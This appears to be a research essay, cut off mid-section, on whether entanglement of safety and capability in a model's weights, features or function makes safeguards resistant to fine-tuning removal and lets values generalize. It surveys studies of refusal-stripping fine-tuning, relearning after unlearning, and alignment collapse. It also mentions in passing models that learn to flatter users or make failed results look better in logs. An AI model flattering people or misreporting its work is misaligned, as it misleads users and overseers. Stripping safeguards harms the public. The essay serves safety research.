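# Which level of entanglement makes safety training hard to remove, and which makes values generalize

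## The two properties and the three levels of entanglement

Developers first train a large language model on a huge amount of text, which gives it most of its knowledge and skill. They then train it to behave well, for example to be honest or to refuse requests for help with a weapon. A stable tendency to behave in such a way is called a *disposition*. The same network holds both the dispositions and the general capability, and sometimes changing one also changes the other, which is called *entanglement*.

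Entanglement between safety and capability could make models safer in two ways, although engineers often find it a nuisance. First, someone who downloads a model and tries to train out its refusals might ruin the model in the process. This resistance to removal is called *tamper resistance*. Second, a model that keeps learning new skills might apply its values to each new one. This extension of values beyond their training is called *value generalization*. Safety and capability can overlap in a network's weights, in its internal features, or in the function it computes, and the same kind of overlap may not produce both properties. The *split thesis* holds that overlap in the weights governs tamper resistance, while overlap in features and function governs value generalization.

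### Weights, activations, features and gradients

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron passes a number to neurons in the next layer, and each connection multiplies that number by its strength, or *weight*. (*Parameter* means nearly the same thing.) The numbers that neurons output for a particular input are called *activations*. Activations change with every word, while the weights stay the same from one prompt to the next.

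*Features* are patterns that the network has learned to detect in its input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an image model whose first layers detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. A language model may have a feature for French text, or for a request that sounds dangerous. A feature is seldom confined to one neuron. If a layer has 4,000 neurons, its activations at any moment are a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and researchers usually look for a feature as a *direction* in that space. The further the point lies along the direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

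Training changes a model's weights to reduce its *loss*, a measure of how far its outputs are from the desired ones. The *gradient* of the loss gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Each training step shifts the weights slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient, which lowers the loss a little. Pre-training repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months. *Fine-tuning* continues the procedure on a much smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose, which may be harmful. For example, anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model and fine-tune it to remove its refusals.

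### Tamper resistance as a hitting time

*Tampering* means changing a released model's weights to remove a safeguard, usually by fine-tuning, but sometimes by pruning (deleting weights) or merging two models into one. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a defender can at best make removal laborious. Tamper resistance is therefore measured by how much training an attacker needs to remove a safeguard while keeping the model useful.

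Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, express this amount as a *hitting time*, the term in probability theory for the first moment at which a process reaches some target:

τ = min { t : E[L(θₜ)] ≤ ε }

Here θ₀ stands for the released weights and θₜ for the weights after t steps of the attack. L is the attacker's loss, the model's average error on the attacker's dataset, which might pair dangerous questions with helpful answers. A low L means the model now does what the attacker wants. E averages over the random elements of the attack, such as the order of the examples, and ε is the threshold for success. If the loss never falls to ε, τ is infinite.

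The number means little without a description of the attack that produced it. Rosati and colleagues ask researchers to state which weights the attacker trains, the optimizer (the rule that converts gradients into weight changes), the step size and how the data is sampled. If a defender claims resistance to a whole family of attacks, the number should come from the fastest attack in that family, because weaker attacks make a defence look stronger than it is. Casper and colleagues observe that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples, while the most that outside testers have found is resistance to several hundred steps.

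The attacker's target also has to include a limit on damage, because a model that can no longer write coherently is useless to the attacker. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if the model complies with more unsafe requests and keeps most of its general ability. Its experiments set the limit at a 10% relative drop on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Raising the limit to 20% increased the measured harmfulness further. With no limit, some models scored as harmful but had lost much of the skill that would make their help useful. A hitting time should therefore be reported together with the loss of usefulness.

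Fine-tuning for many steps isn't necessarily expensive, either. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, compute and effort as competing measures of fine-tuning, and they point out that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The step count also depends on more than what the model does at release. A *function-preserving reparameterization*, which changes the weights but leaves every output the same, can raise or lower it.

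### Value generalization: spread and extension

A trained value generalizes if it governs behaviour in situations, tasks and capabilities that its training did not cover. Measuring this first requires a test for whether a model holds a value at all. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) starts from the psychologist Milton Rokeach's idea that values are standards that guide action and show most clearly under challenge. Each of its test scenarios sets two values against each other and offers exactly two actions, one in line with each value. For example, a request for a glowing reference for a friend who was a poor employee would set honesty against loyalty. Another language model judges how well each response fits a given value, and the average over many scenarios gives a score between 0 and 1.

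Liu and colleagues then fine-tune a model on one value, v₁, and look at what happens to another, v₂. Write a for the original model's score on v₂ and a′ for its score after training on v₁. Their generalization score is

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ ≥ a, and (a′ − a) / a otherwise.

When the score rises, G is the share of the possible improvement that training achieved. Suppose a model sides with honesty in 60% of conflicts, and training on humility raises this to 80%. Then G = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. If the figure instead fell to 45%, the model would lose a quarter of its original score, and G would be −0.25. A G of −1 would mean that the model never sided with honesty after training.

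G measures *spread*, which is how much training one value affects other values. *Extension* is whether the trained value still governs the model's behavior when the model gains a new capability. To measure extension, one would train the value, teach the model a new skill with data unrelated to the value, and compare the model's score for that value on tasks that need the skill with its score on familiar tasks. A model trained for honesty might also become fairer and more modest in conversation, which is wide spread, but still make a failed result look better in the log once it can run software experiments on its own. It is just as conceivable that the model would stay honest in those experiments without having become fairer or more modest.

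Extension may not happen automatically. Developers commonly train a reward model on human judgments and then train the language model to score well on it. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that such a reward model may fail to capture the right preferences in domains its training data didn't cover. A new capability takes the model into such domains. The experiments of Liu and colleagues do not settle whether extension is automatic, because they vary the value being tested, not the model's capabilities. The split thesis is about extension, so evidence about spread bears on it only indirectly.

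### Overlap in weights, in features and in function

*Weight-level entanglement* means that safety and capability depend on the same parameters, or that training one changes the other. *The Ups and Downs of Backprop Weights* (Chindemi and Grewe, 2026) compares this to an electric motor in which every part contributes to every job, so nobody can repair or improve one function without retuning the whole machine. One test for it is ablation, which means setting the weights that seem to carry safety to zero and seeing what else breaks.

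Another test takes the gradient g of a safety loss and the gradient h of a capability loss and computes their *cosine*, g·h / (|g||h|), which runs from −1 to 1. An attacker who wants to undo safety training moves the weights along g, which raises the safety loss. If the cosine is positive, a small step along g also raises the capability loss, which is what a defender wants. If the cosine is zero, the step leaves capability unchanged, and if it is negative, the step improves capability.

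A gradient describes a single training step. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) compares the total weight changes from two whole fine-tuning runs. The method extracts the main directions of each change, adds up the squared dot products between the two sets of directions, and divides by the size of the smaller set. The result, called the *mode subspace overlap*, is 0 when the two sets are perpendicular and 1 when they span the same space. Two random sets of 400 directions in a 4,000-dimensional space score 0.1 on average, so a raw score needs to be compared with the score expected by chance.

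In *feature-level entanglement*, safety and capability use the same directions in activation space. A common way to find such a direction is to compute a *persona vector*, which is the average activation over responses that express a trait minus the average over responses that oppose it. The same method can produce a vector for a capability, for instance from careful and careless solutions to the same problems. The cosine between the trait and capability vectors measures their overlap.

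Chindemi and Grewe argue that we cannot tell which weights produce two features just from knowing that the features share a direction, and that even cleanly separate features can come from weights that nobody could edit separately.

At the level of function, the inside of the network drops out of the picture and only inputs and outputs count. *Function-level entanglement* holds if no similarly competent input-output behaviour lacks the disposition, or if every one that does is costly to reach. Write C(f) for the competence of a function f, and f₀ for the function that the released model computes:

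Δ = C(f₀) − max { C(f) : f lacks the disposition }

Δ is the smallest loss of competence needed to remove the disposition by any method. A large Δ is easiest to imagine when a skill depends on the disposition. For example, a model that garbles its own intermediate results will fail at long calculations whatever its weights are, so some kind of accuracy seems inseparable from that skill. Declining to discuss weapons doesn't support a skill in this way.

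Nobody can search through all possible functions, so researchers can only find upper bounds on Δ. If an attack removes refusal and reduces the model's competence by a tenth, Δ is at most a tenth. A failed attack proves little, because a better one may exist. Refusal looks loosely attached by this standard, because Hossain and colleagues found a highly effective attack within the 10% limit for every one of the 21 models they studied.

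The phrase "costly to reach" can make the argument circular. Suppose we take the maximum only over functions that an attacker can reach within 1,000 training steps. This restriction can only increase Δ, but it also makes Δ depend on the hitting time, so it would be circular to argue that function-level entanglement in this narrower sense *causes* tamper resistance. Explaining tamper resistance therefore requires the unrestricted Δ.

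A network's internal structure can be a poor guide to its behaviour. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) presents the hypothesis that networks often use several separate mechanisms for what should be one concept, and that behaviours influence each other when they should be independent. *DeepSight* (2026), a safety testing toolkit, includes an index of how much different safety attributes share neurons, and good separation on this index does not guarantee a good safety score. The index compares safety attributes with each other, not with capability, so this result is only an analogy to entanglement between safety and capability.

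### A network with four weights

The measures can disagree even in a tiny network. Take a single layer that multiplies an input of two numbers by the matrix

W = a·ssᵀ + b·ccᵀ, with s = (1, 1)/√2 and c = (1, −1)/√2.

The vector s is the safety feature and c the capability feature. Multiplying an input by ssᵀ picks out the part of it that lies along s, so a sets how strongly the layer responds to s, and b does the same for c. With a = 1 and b = 3,

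W = [[2, −1], [−1, 2]].

The two diagonal entries equal (a + b)/2 and the other two equal (a − b)/2. Every weight depends on both a and b, so no single weight is a "safety weight", and the entanglement is total when measured by the number of shared parameters.

Yet the two features are perpendicular, since s·c = (1 − 1)/2 = 0. The gradients do not overlap either. A small change in a moves W along ssᵀ, whose entries are all ½, and a small change in b moves it along ccᵀ, whose entries are ½, −½, −½ and ½. The products of matching entries sum to ¼ − ¼ − ¼ + ¼ = 0. Δ is also zero, because setting a = 0 and keeping b = 3 removes the layer's response to s without changing its response to c.

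An attacker can get there with ordinary fine-tuning, by feeding in s and training for an output of zero. The attack loss is a²/2, and each gradient step of size 0.1 multiplies a by 0.9. The loss starts at 0.5 and first falls below 0.005 at step 22, the hitting time for that threshold. By then each of the four weights has dropped by about 0.45 and b is still exactly 3, so sharing every parameter has not protected the safety response at all.

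The same weights and features can produce interference under one attack and none under another, depending on the attacker's data. Suppose the attacker has no clean example of s and trains the layer on the input (1, 0), an equal blend of s and c, to keep the c part of its response and drop the s part. Training on this one example until the error is zero gives W = [[1.5, −1], [−1.5, 2]]. Half of the safety response survives, and the output for c changes from 3c to 3c − s/2. A gradient cosine therefore depends on both the network and the dataset, and reports should name both. In real networks, which have many nonlinear layers between a weight and a feature, perpendicular features no longer ensure perpendicular gradients.

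### Missing knowledge, refusal and values

The kind of safeguard also matters. A model may not help with a pathogen because it lacks the knowledge, because it has the knowledge but refuses, or because it holds a value, such as care for human life, that would also guide it in cases where nobody trained it to refuse.

Developers keep knowledge out of a model mainly by filtering its pre-training data, so an attacker has to teach the model what it lacks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that filtering out text about biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to learning those capabilities by fine-tuning than baseline methods applied after pre-training. Rosati and colleagues dispute that the missing information itself explains this kind of gap. Casper and colleagues review evidence that filtering gives durable protection when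 it covers an entire scientific domain, but not when it targets simpler propensities such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests. The protection is also limited because a model without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when its prompt included a textbook or a scientific paper.

A model that refuses a request still has the knowledge, so an attacker only has to unlock it. Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish *suppressing* a capability from *removing* it, and they class the usual training on demonstrations and preferences as mostly suppression.

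Values differ from both in that they depend on context. A toxicology student and a poisoner may ask the same question about a poison, and a model with good values should treat them differently. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore want to separate alignment, which is soft and sensitive to context, from what they call capability control, which sets hard limits that hold in every context. Hard limits are also much easier to test, because the same answers are forbidden no matter who asks.

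Most tampering research concerns knowledge and refusal. Hossain and colleagues concentrate on refusal, and Rosati and colleagues measure how long knowledge and task skills take to recover. Liu and colleagues study values but do not try to remove them by fine-tuning. Comparing tamper resistance with value generalization therefore tends to involve different safeguards as well as different properties. If refusal is easy to remove while honesty generalizes widely, the cause may be the level of entanglement, or it may be that refusal is a shallower thing to train than honesty. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to measure both how many training steps it takes to remove a single value and how far that same value generalizes.

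## The case that weights govern removal and features govern generalization

Nobody seems to have stated the split thesis as a whole. Its claim about removal comes from research on *unlearning*, training a finished model to lose some knowledge or skill. Its claim about generalization comes from position papers and from online forum debates about whether a model's values will keep up with its capabilities.

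In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) attribute the durability of unlearning to the weights. They made image classifiers unlearn particular training images, which lowered accuracy on those images to around 50%. Further training on only other images raised it back to nearly 100%. The distance unlearning had moved a model's weights predicted how well the model would resist this recovery, as did *linear mode connectivity*, meaning that the loss stays low along the straight line between the old weights and the new ones.

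*You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that alignment needs a mathematical account of how structure in the training data shapes structure inside the model, and how both lead to generalization. The paper proposes a research programme rather than reporting a finding, and its argument is compatible with weights mattering a great deal.

### The argument, premise by premise

1. Fine-tuning changes a model one step at a time, and each step depends on the gradient at the current weights.
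2. Networks with different weights can compute the same function and still have different gradients.
3. So the number of steps an attacker needs depends on the weights, and nobody can read it off from the model's outputs.
4. When safety and capability share weights, training away the safety damages the capability, so the attacker needs more training to end up with a useful model.
5. As long as nobody trains the model further, its response to a new input depends on which features the input activates and what the later layers do with them.
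6. So a value reaches a new situation if that situation activates the features to which training attached the value.
7. The more features a value shares with general capability, the more new situations will activate them.

Premises 1 to 4 are meant to show that weight-level entanglement governs tamper resistance, and premises 5 to 7 that feature-level entanglement governs value generalization. Function-level entanglement is the extreme case of feature-level entanglement. If every competent function has the value, any model that handles a new situation competently will show the value there.

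A network with two weights is enough to illustrate premise 2. Suppose it multiplies its input by u and then by v, and write p for the product uv. A gradient step of small size η changes p by about

−η (u² + v²) L′(p)

where L′(p) is the slope of the loss with respect to p. With u = v = 1, the factor in brackets is 2. With u = 10 and v = 0.1, the product is still 1 and every output is the same, but the factor is 100.01, so the same step changes the output about fifty times as much. An attacker could cancel this advantage by choosing a different step size, so a fair test of premise 3 has to let the attacker try several.

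### Same outputs, different relearning

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Their safeguard is the absence of a skill, and the attack is *relearning*, or fine-tuning the model until the skill comes back. They trained a *reference model* on both wanted and unwanted material. To represent perfect removal, they trained an *oracle* with the same architecture on only the wanted material.

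They did this in two settings. In the language setting, English was the wanted skill and Korean was the unwanted one. The models had 100 million parameters. The reference model trained on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of each language, and the oracle trained on a billion tokens of English alone. In the arithmetic setting, addition and subtraction were the wanted skills, and multiplication and division were the unwanted ones. These models had 300 million parameters and trained for 1,000 steps on calculations mixed with English text.

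The next step was *distillation*, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher). The oracle was the teacher for two students. One started from the reference model's weights, so it could already use Korean or multiply, and the other started from random weights. Both trained on the oracle's outputs for wanted and unwanted material. The loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability distributions are identical, and it fell close to zero for both students.

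Both students were trained to match the oracle's outputs, but they relearned the unwanted skill at different speeds, so outputs alone don't determine how quickly a model relearns. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned all three models on the unwanted material for 500 steps, using about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million tokens of arithmetic data. They repeated the attack at ten step sizes from 0.000001 to 0.001, checked progress every five steps, and highlighted the attacker's best result at each check. The student that started from the reference model regained the skill quickly, while the student that started from random weights relearned about as slowly as the oracle. The gap appeared at every step size, so it can't be explained by the attacker choosing a poor one.

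Function-level entanglement cannot explain this gap, because its measure, Δ, depends only on the function a model computes. The two students compute nearly the same function, so they have nearly the same Δ, yet one is much easier to retrain. A divergence close to zero still allows small differences, and the students could differ more on text unlike the training material. But such small differences alone seem unlikely to produce so large a gap in relearning.

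The experiment doesn't separate weights from features, though. Distillation matched the students' outputs but didn't constrain their hidden activations. The student that started from the reference model may well have kept its internal features for Korean while its last layers stopped using them. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports a case in which features and behaviour returned together. Unlearning cut the score of Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter language model, on the targeted material from 78.90 to 0, and relearning restored it to 78.21. A measure of how far the model's activations had shifted from the original rose to 31.66 after unlearning and fell to 1.04 after relearning. Nobody can tell from these figures whether the surviving weights or the surviving features made recovery easy.

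A model's outputs after unlearning can also fail to predict relearning in image generators. *UNO* (2025) made image generators forget one class of image, attacked them with 50 training updates, and compared them with models retrained without that class and attacked in the same way. After the attack, every unlearned model produced fewer of the forgotten images than the retrained model on a dataset of handwritten digits, but more on a dataset of celebrity faces. The unlearned models' behaviour immediately after unlearning did not reliably predict which would happen.

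### Buying resistance with noise and distillation

Developers seldom have an oracle, because building one requires filtering all the pre-training data and retraining from scratch. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced it with a model that had gone through one of three ordinary unlearning methods. The first raises the loss on unwanted material while lowering it on wanted material. The second, MaxEnt, makes the model's predictions on unwanted material as uncertain as possible. The third, RMU, pushes the model's activations on unwanted material towards a random direction.

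Each unlearned model then served as the teacher for a student with random starting weights. With all three methods, the student relearned more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases nearly as slowly as the oracle. The weakest result came from RMU in arithmetic, where unlearning had already gone badly. The RMU teacher solved only 62% of the problems it was meant to still solve, compared with 80% for the MaxEnt teacher.

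Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

where N is random noise of the sort used to initialize a network, α sets how much of the old weights to give up, and β sets the scale of the noise. With α = 0 the model stays as it was, and with α = β = 1 nothing of it remains. Distillation continues until the student reaches at least 95% of its teacher's performance on the wanted material or has gone once through the pre-training data.

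More damage increased resistance but took longer to repair. In the language setting, resistance rose roughly linearly with compute, and a damage level of α = 0.2 already helped noticeably. In arithmetic, clear gains began only at about α = 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the compute and needing labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data.

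These gains shrank on a more realistic task. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with about 2 billion parameters, and tested it on WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons. UNDO slowed relearning but also lowered the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by 4.88% on average. Other methods reached a similar trade-off. The repair was probably too short. It used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the original pre-training data, which limited α to 0.25. At α = 0.6, the setting that worked well in the small models, the model's MMLU score fell from 0.55 to 0.25, the score expected from random guessing on four-option questions.

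### Does overlap do the protecting?

Everything so far supports premise 3 but not premise 4, the only premise about removal that mentions overlap. The student with random starting weights resisted relearning because it had never learned Korean, and nothing suggests that its English was tied to the safeguard. Lee and colleagues didn't measure entanglement. They mention it once, as other researchers' explanation for why unlearned skills come back quickly, which would make a safeguard easier to remove. The network with two weights shows that weights can matter without overlap, since it does only one job.

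Damaging the weights could also work for reasons unrelated to overlap. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) also mixes a model's weights with random ones, and justifies this by the *condition number*, the ratio between the most and the least that a matrix stretches an input. A high ratio generally slows gradient descent. The ratio is typically high at initialization and falls during training, so random weights would restore some of the early slowness. But this can't fully explain UNDO, because Lee and colleagues found that shrinking the weights without adding noise can also be effective, and multiplying a matrix by a constant doesn't change its condition number.

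Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, come closer to measuring overlap itself. They object to using the distance between old and new weights as a predictor, because a random change can be large and simply wreck the model. What matters, in their view, is where the change falls. They score how much a weight belongs to the forgotten material by

F = |W| · x_f / (x_r + ε)

where W is the weight, x_f and x_r are the strengths of its input on forgotten and retained material, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Swapping x_f and x_r gives R, the score for retained material. Their predictor is the cosine between F and the squared weight changes, minus the cosine between R and the same changes. It is high when unlearning has changed the weights that matter mainly for the forgotten material and left the others alone.

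Across 30 unlearned models, this predictor had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the amount of forgotten text that returned under attack, compared with −0.36 for distance. A correlation of −1 would mean that the predictor ordered the models perfectly. Chen and colleagues had also designed an unlearning method around the same principle, which could have made their predictor look better than it was. When they left out the models made with that method, the correlation was still −0.74, while the correlation for distance weakened to −0.10.

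So the edits that lasted were the ones with less overlap. This is because, in a linear layer, the gradient for a weight is proportional to the activation that feeds into it. If that activation is zero on retained material, training on retained material cannot change the weight, and the edit survives. The protection weakens once the attacker has examples of the forgotten material, because those examples activate the same inputs again. On a 14-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues' method gave the lowest score on dangerous cyber questions after the attack, but it had reduced the MMLU score from 79% to 67%.

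Overlap can even help the attacker, because repairing a model's general capability can also undo part of the safeguard. One method that Chen and colleagues tested, gradient ascent, raises the loss on the material to be forgotten. It badly damaged a small Llama model's general usefulness, leaving it at 0.199 on their scale. Training on retained material alone then raised usefulness to 0.598. It also raised the score for recovering the forgotten text from 0.086 to 0.284, although the attacker had shown the model none of that text.

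Premise 4 is the reverse claim, that undoing the safeguard harms the capability. It holds only if the gradient cosine defined earlier is positive, and here the attack behaves as if it were negative. "Shared weights" covers both cases, so premise 4 should be narrowed to the claim that overlap protects a safeguard only when the steps that remove it also make the model worse at what the attacker wants. Some developers deliberately couple the two gradients in their safeguards, and those safeguards test the narrower premise much better than ordinary unlearning does.

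There is also evidence that features affect how hard training is to remove, which weakens the claim that weights alone govern removal. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) splits a model's activations into perpendicular directions and proves how fast each recovers when an attacker trains on data similar to the forgotten material. The gap between the unlearned and original activations closes exponentially, at a rate proportional to σ², the strength of the original activations along that direction. After T steps, the recovered share is 1 − exp(−cσ²T), where c is a constant. By the time a direction with σ² = 1 has recovered 63%, one with σ² = 4 has recovered 98%. The proof treats training as linear, which only approximates a real network. If the approximation is roughly right, predicting relearning requires looking at features as well as weights.

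Finally, a difference in relearning speed may provide little security. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct by fine-tuning all its weights on roughly a thousand questions about hazardous biology. None of the methods prevented relearning, given enough attempts at different step sizes.

### Why a value might travel with a concept

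The claim about generalization has far less experimental support, and its most explicit defence is a pair of arguments from alignment forums.

One of them starts from the purpose of concepts. A sensory representation, such as the taste of sugar, covers inputs that are alike on the surface. A concept such as *nutritious* applies to foods that look and taste nothing alike, including foods not yet invented. A value attached to a concept should therefore generalize further than one attached to surface cues. People supposedly show both patterns. Our innate drives respond to sensory cues, because the genome has room for little else, and they misfire in modern surroundings. The considered goals of educated adults are about concepts and mostly hold up when new technology arrives. The practical advice is to pick a goal from what the model already understands, for instance by describing it in plain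 language, and to rely less on rewarding individual behaviours.

This fits language models fairly well, because pre-training gives them concepts of honesty and harm before anyone trains their behaviour. It also supplies a mechanism for premise 7. If the model uses a concept in many kinds of work, a value attached to that concept will be active in all of them.

The other argument is a hypothesis that a model's alignment depends mostly on whichever part of its training produced its capabilities. A pupil who has to write "I will not lie" a hundred times learns very little about honesty, while a child whose parents bring up honesty every day for years probably learns more. The child has had more training, but in the forum argument the amount matters less than whether the training also taught the model its capabilities. The habits that drive a model through a long project come from the training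 that taught it to carry out long projects. If caring about honesty was part of how it learned to succeed, honesty will be part of those habits. Current models spend most of their training on predicting text and solving coding or mathematics problems, so their ethical training is more like a single course at school.

Other forum members dispute this. One reply is that training's resemblance to real use matters more than where the capabilities came from, and that the pupil's lines fail because writing on a blackboard is nothing like being tempted to lie. Another is that a coding exercise gives a model no reason to care whether humans stay in control, even when the reward is perfect, because human control isn't at stake in the exercise. A model might also learn its skills separately and then use them to serve values it learned in a short period of careful training.

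Neither argument includes a measurement, and both rely heavily on analogies with people. The argument from training history is about entanglement only if learning a skill through a value leaves the two sharing features afterwards, which is plausible but is a further claim.

### Knowing a value without acting on it

Sceptics reply that a model can understand a value without being moved by it. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares argues this by analogy to evolution. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors to pass on their genes by giving them hunger and sexual desire. They couldn't understand genetic fitness, and when humans eventually did, they still didn't want it. They invented condoms and went on enjoying good food. Soares similarly expects AI systems' capabilities to extend far beyond training, but not their alignment.

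His explanation is that many kinds of training produce the same habits of accurate thinking, because those habits are useful everywhere, while nothing comparable pushes a system towards the goals its developers prefer. Forum writers have developed this into an argument about errors. If a model has learned a wrong rule for converting units, its programs will fail, and it can use the failure to find and fix the rule. But if it has learned to flatter people instead of being honest with them, users will be pleased, so the results give it no reason to correct its goal.

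Soares also anticipates the contrary evidence that language models answer questions about moral dilemmas as well as they answer other questions. He considers this almost irrelevant because it tests what a model knows about morality, while he is worried about what it will pursue.

The distinction is easy to express in terms of features. Suppose a layer's activation is h = pv + qt, where v is the direction for a value, t is the direction for a task, and the two are perpendicular unit vectors. If the next layer scores an action by taking the dot product with a vector w, the score is

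w·h = p(w·v) + q(w·t)

When w·v = 0, the value has no effect on the score, however large p is. A researcher who inspected the activations could still recover p exactly and might conclude that the value affects the model's behaviour. Premise 6 therefore requires both that the features are active and that later layers use them to determine behaviour. Measuring the overlap between two directions cannot establish the second condition, so researchers have to change the activation along v and see whether the behaviour changes.

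The evolutionary analogy is weak, however, because our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that selection could link to their motives, whereas a pre-trained language model has a concept of honesty before its behavioural training begins. A related objection, from a reply to Soares's post, is that evolution selected behaviour directly, but an AI system might learn its model of the world, its reward function and its plans separately, which would give designers a distinct place to specify a goal.

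But training may not select the right concept even when the model has it. "What the user will approve of" is also a concept, and it fits most training examples of honesty nearly as well as honesty does. If the model learns to value approval instead, it will generalize the wrong value to every new domain just as efficiently. The forum argument about concepts is a decent reason to expect some value to generalize widely, but which value depends on the training data, and the amount of overlap with capability doesn't determine it.

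### New capabilities usually arrive through training

Premise 5 applies only if nobody trains the model further. But extension concerns models that gain new capabilities, mostly through training, which changes the weights. By premises 1 and 2, two models with identical outputs could then develop differently, and one might lose its honesty during a month of training on software while the other kept it.

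The oracle-matching design could show whether this happens. Researchers would distil an honest teacher into two students with different starting weights until both were equally honest on every test. They would then teach both students the same new skill, using data unrelated to honesty. If the students remained equally honest in tasks that use the skill, the split thesis would have survived a demanding check. If their honesty diverged, weights would govern how honesty extends to new skills as well as how easily it can be removed.

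Models can also gain capabilities while their weights stay the same, for example when someone connects them to a web browser or gives them more time to reason. Premise 5 holds as it stands in these cases, and they are where the split thesis is most plausible. Two models that compute the same function will treat the same web page in the same way, even if their weights differ and an attacker could remove the values from one in a tenth of the time it would take with the other.

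## The case that the shape of the loss, not overlap, governs removal

Safety and capability overlap heavily in the language models that researchers have checked, yet a short fine-tuning run is often enough to remove refusals. That would be surprising if sharing weights with general capability protected safety training. On a rival view, removal depends on the shape of the loss around the released weights: how steep it is, how sharply it curves, and where training leads from there. We couldn't work out any of these from the amount of overlap.

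### Heavy overlap, weak protection

Ponkshe and colleagues looked for a safety region separate from general learning in two Llama and three Qwen models. They compared each model's weights before and after alignment training and took the main directions of the change as a candidate "safety subspace". They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 unsafe answers, and measured how much of each new weight change lay inside that subspace.

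Unsafe training used the subspace no more than maths training did. However, the leading alignment directions had an unusually strong effect on both accuracy and harm. Keeping only the part of the maths update along these directions preserved more accuracy than keeping an equally large random part, and doing the same with the unsafe update preserved more of the harm.

The same thing happened when the researchers mixed one part unsafe answers with four parts maths. Full training on this mixture raised the maths accuracy of Qwen-2.5 3B from 61% to 73%, and its harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 5. Keeping only the leading half of the alignment directions gave 65% and 1.69, while keeping a random half gave 64% and 1.57. Deleting the alignment directions from the update didn't filter out the harm either. Compared with deleting random directions, it reduced maths accuracy faster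 and harmfulness at about the same rate.

A comparison of whole updates by mode subspace overlap found that the unsafe update overlapped most with the maths update. This is surprising because unsafe training might be expected to resemble alignment training run backwards, since both make a model less safe. Activations from two sets of harmful prompts also did not always overlap more with each other than with activations from maths prompts. All these tests detect only linear subspaces, so they can't rule out a more complicated separation.

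Unsafe fine-tuning worked despite this overlap. It raised the harmfulness of Llama 3.2 1B from 2.80 to 4.07, but that of Qwen-2.5 1.5B only from 1.55 to 2.09, so ease of removal varies between models. Hossain and colleagues still found an effective attack on all 21 models they tested.

Subspace overlap ignores sign, which partly explains the puzzle. A weight change and its reverse span the same directions, so their overlap is 1, even though one undoes the other. So we can't infer from heavy overlap whether removing safety would damage the model's maths, and overlap protects the safeguard only if it would.

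### How harmless training reaches safety

Overlap may even make safety training easier to remove. Developers often fine-tune models on ordinary material such as maths problems, and this sometimes makes the models stop refusing harmful requests. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) begins with an argument that this should be rare.

The argument uses *curvature*, the rate at which a slope changes. At a minimum of the loss the slope is zero, and moving a distance d along a direction with curvature λ raises the loss by ½λd². When λ is large, even a small move raises the loss a lot. Springer and colleagues measure the curvature of safety with the *Fisher information matrix*, which describes how strongly small weight changes alter a model's output probabilities. They call the directions with the largest curvature *alignment-sensitive*.

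Suppose a model has n weights and d alignment-sensitive directions, and an unrelated task pushes the weights in a random direction. On average, a share d/n of the push's squared length lies in the sensitive directions. With a billion weights and a thousand sensitive directions, that share is one millionth. Springer and colleagues treat this as a null model, meaning what should happen if the task has no systematic connection with safety and the geometry stays fixed.

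Earlier findings fit it badly. Springer and colleagues cite experiments in which fewer than 100 steps on ordinary instructions sharply reduced refusals, and others in which deleting a particular 3% of the weights destroyed safety while deleting a random 3% did almost nothing. They explain such failures by the way training paths bend. Their *alignment instability condition* has three parts:

1. Safety is sensitive to a small number of directions, and the loss curves sharply along them.
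2. The fine-tuning gradient at the start is almost perpendicular to those directions.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the path towards them anyway.

Write g for the fine-tuning gradient at the released weights and H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by about

−t g + ½ t² H g

By condition 2, the term −t g has almost no component along the sensitive directions. The other term can point along them, and it grows with t². The damage grows with the square of the distance moved in those directions, so it grows with t⁴. Springer and colleagues prove that early in training the loss of safety is at least proportional to λγ²t⁴, where γ is the strength of the bending.

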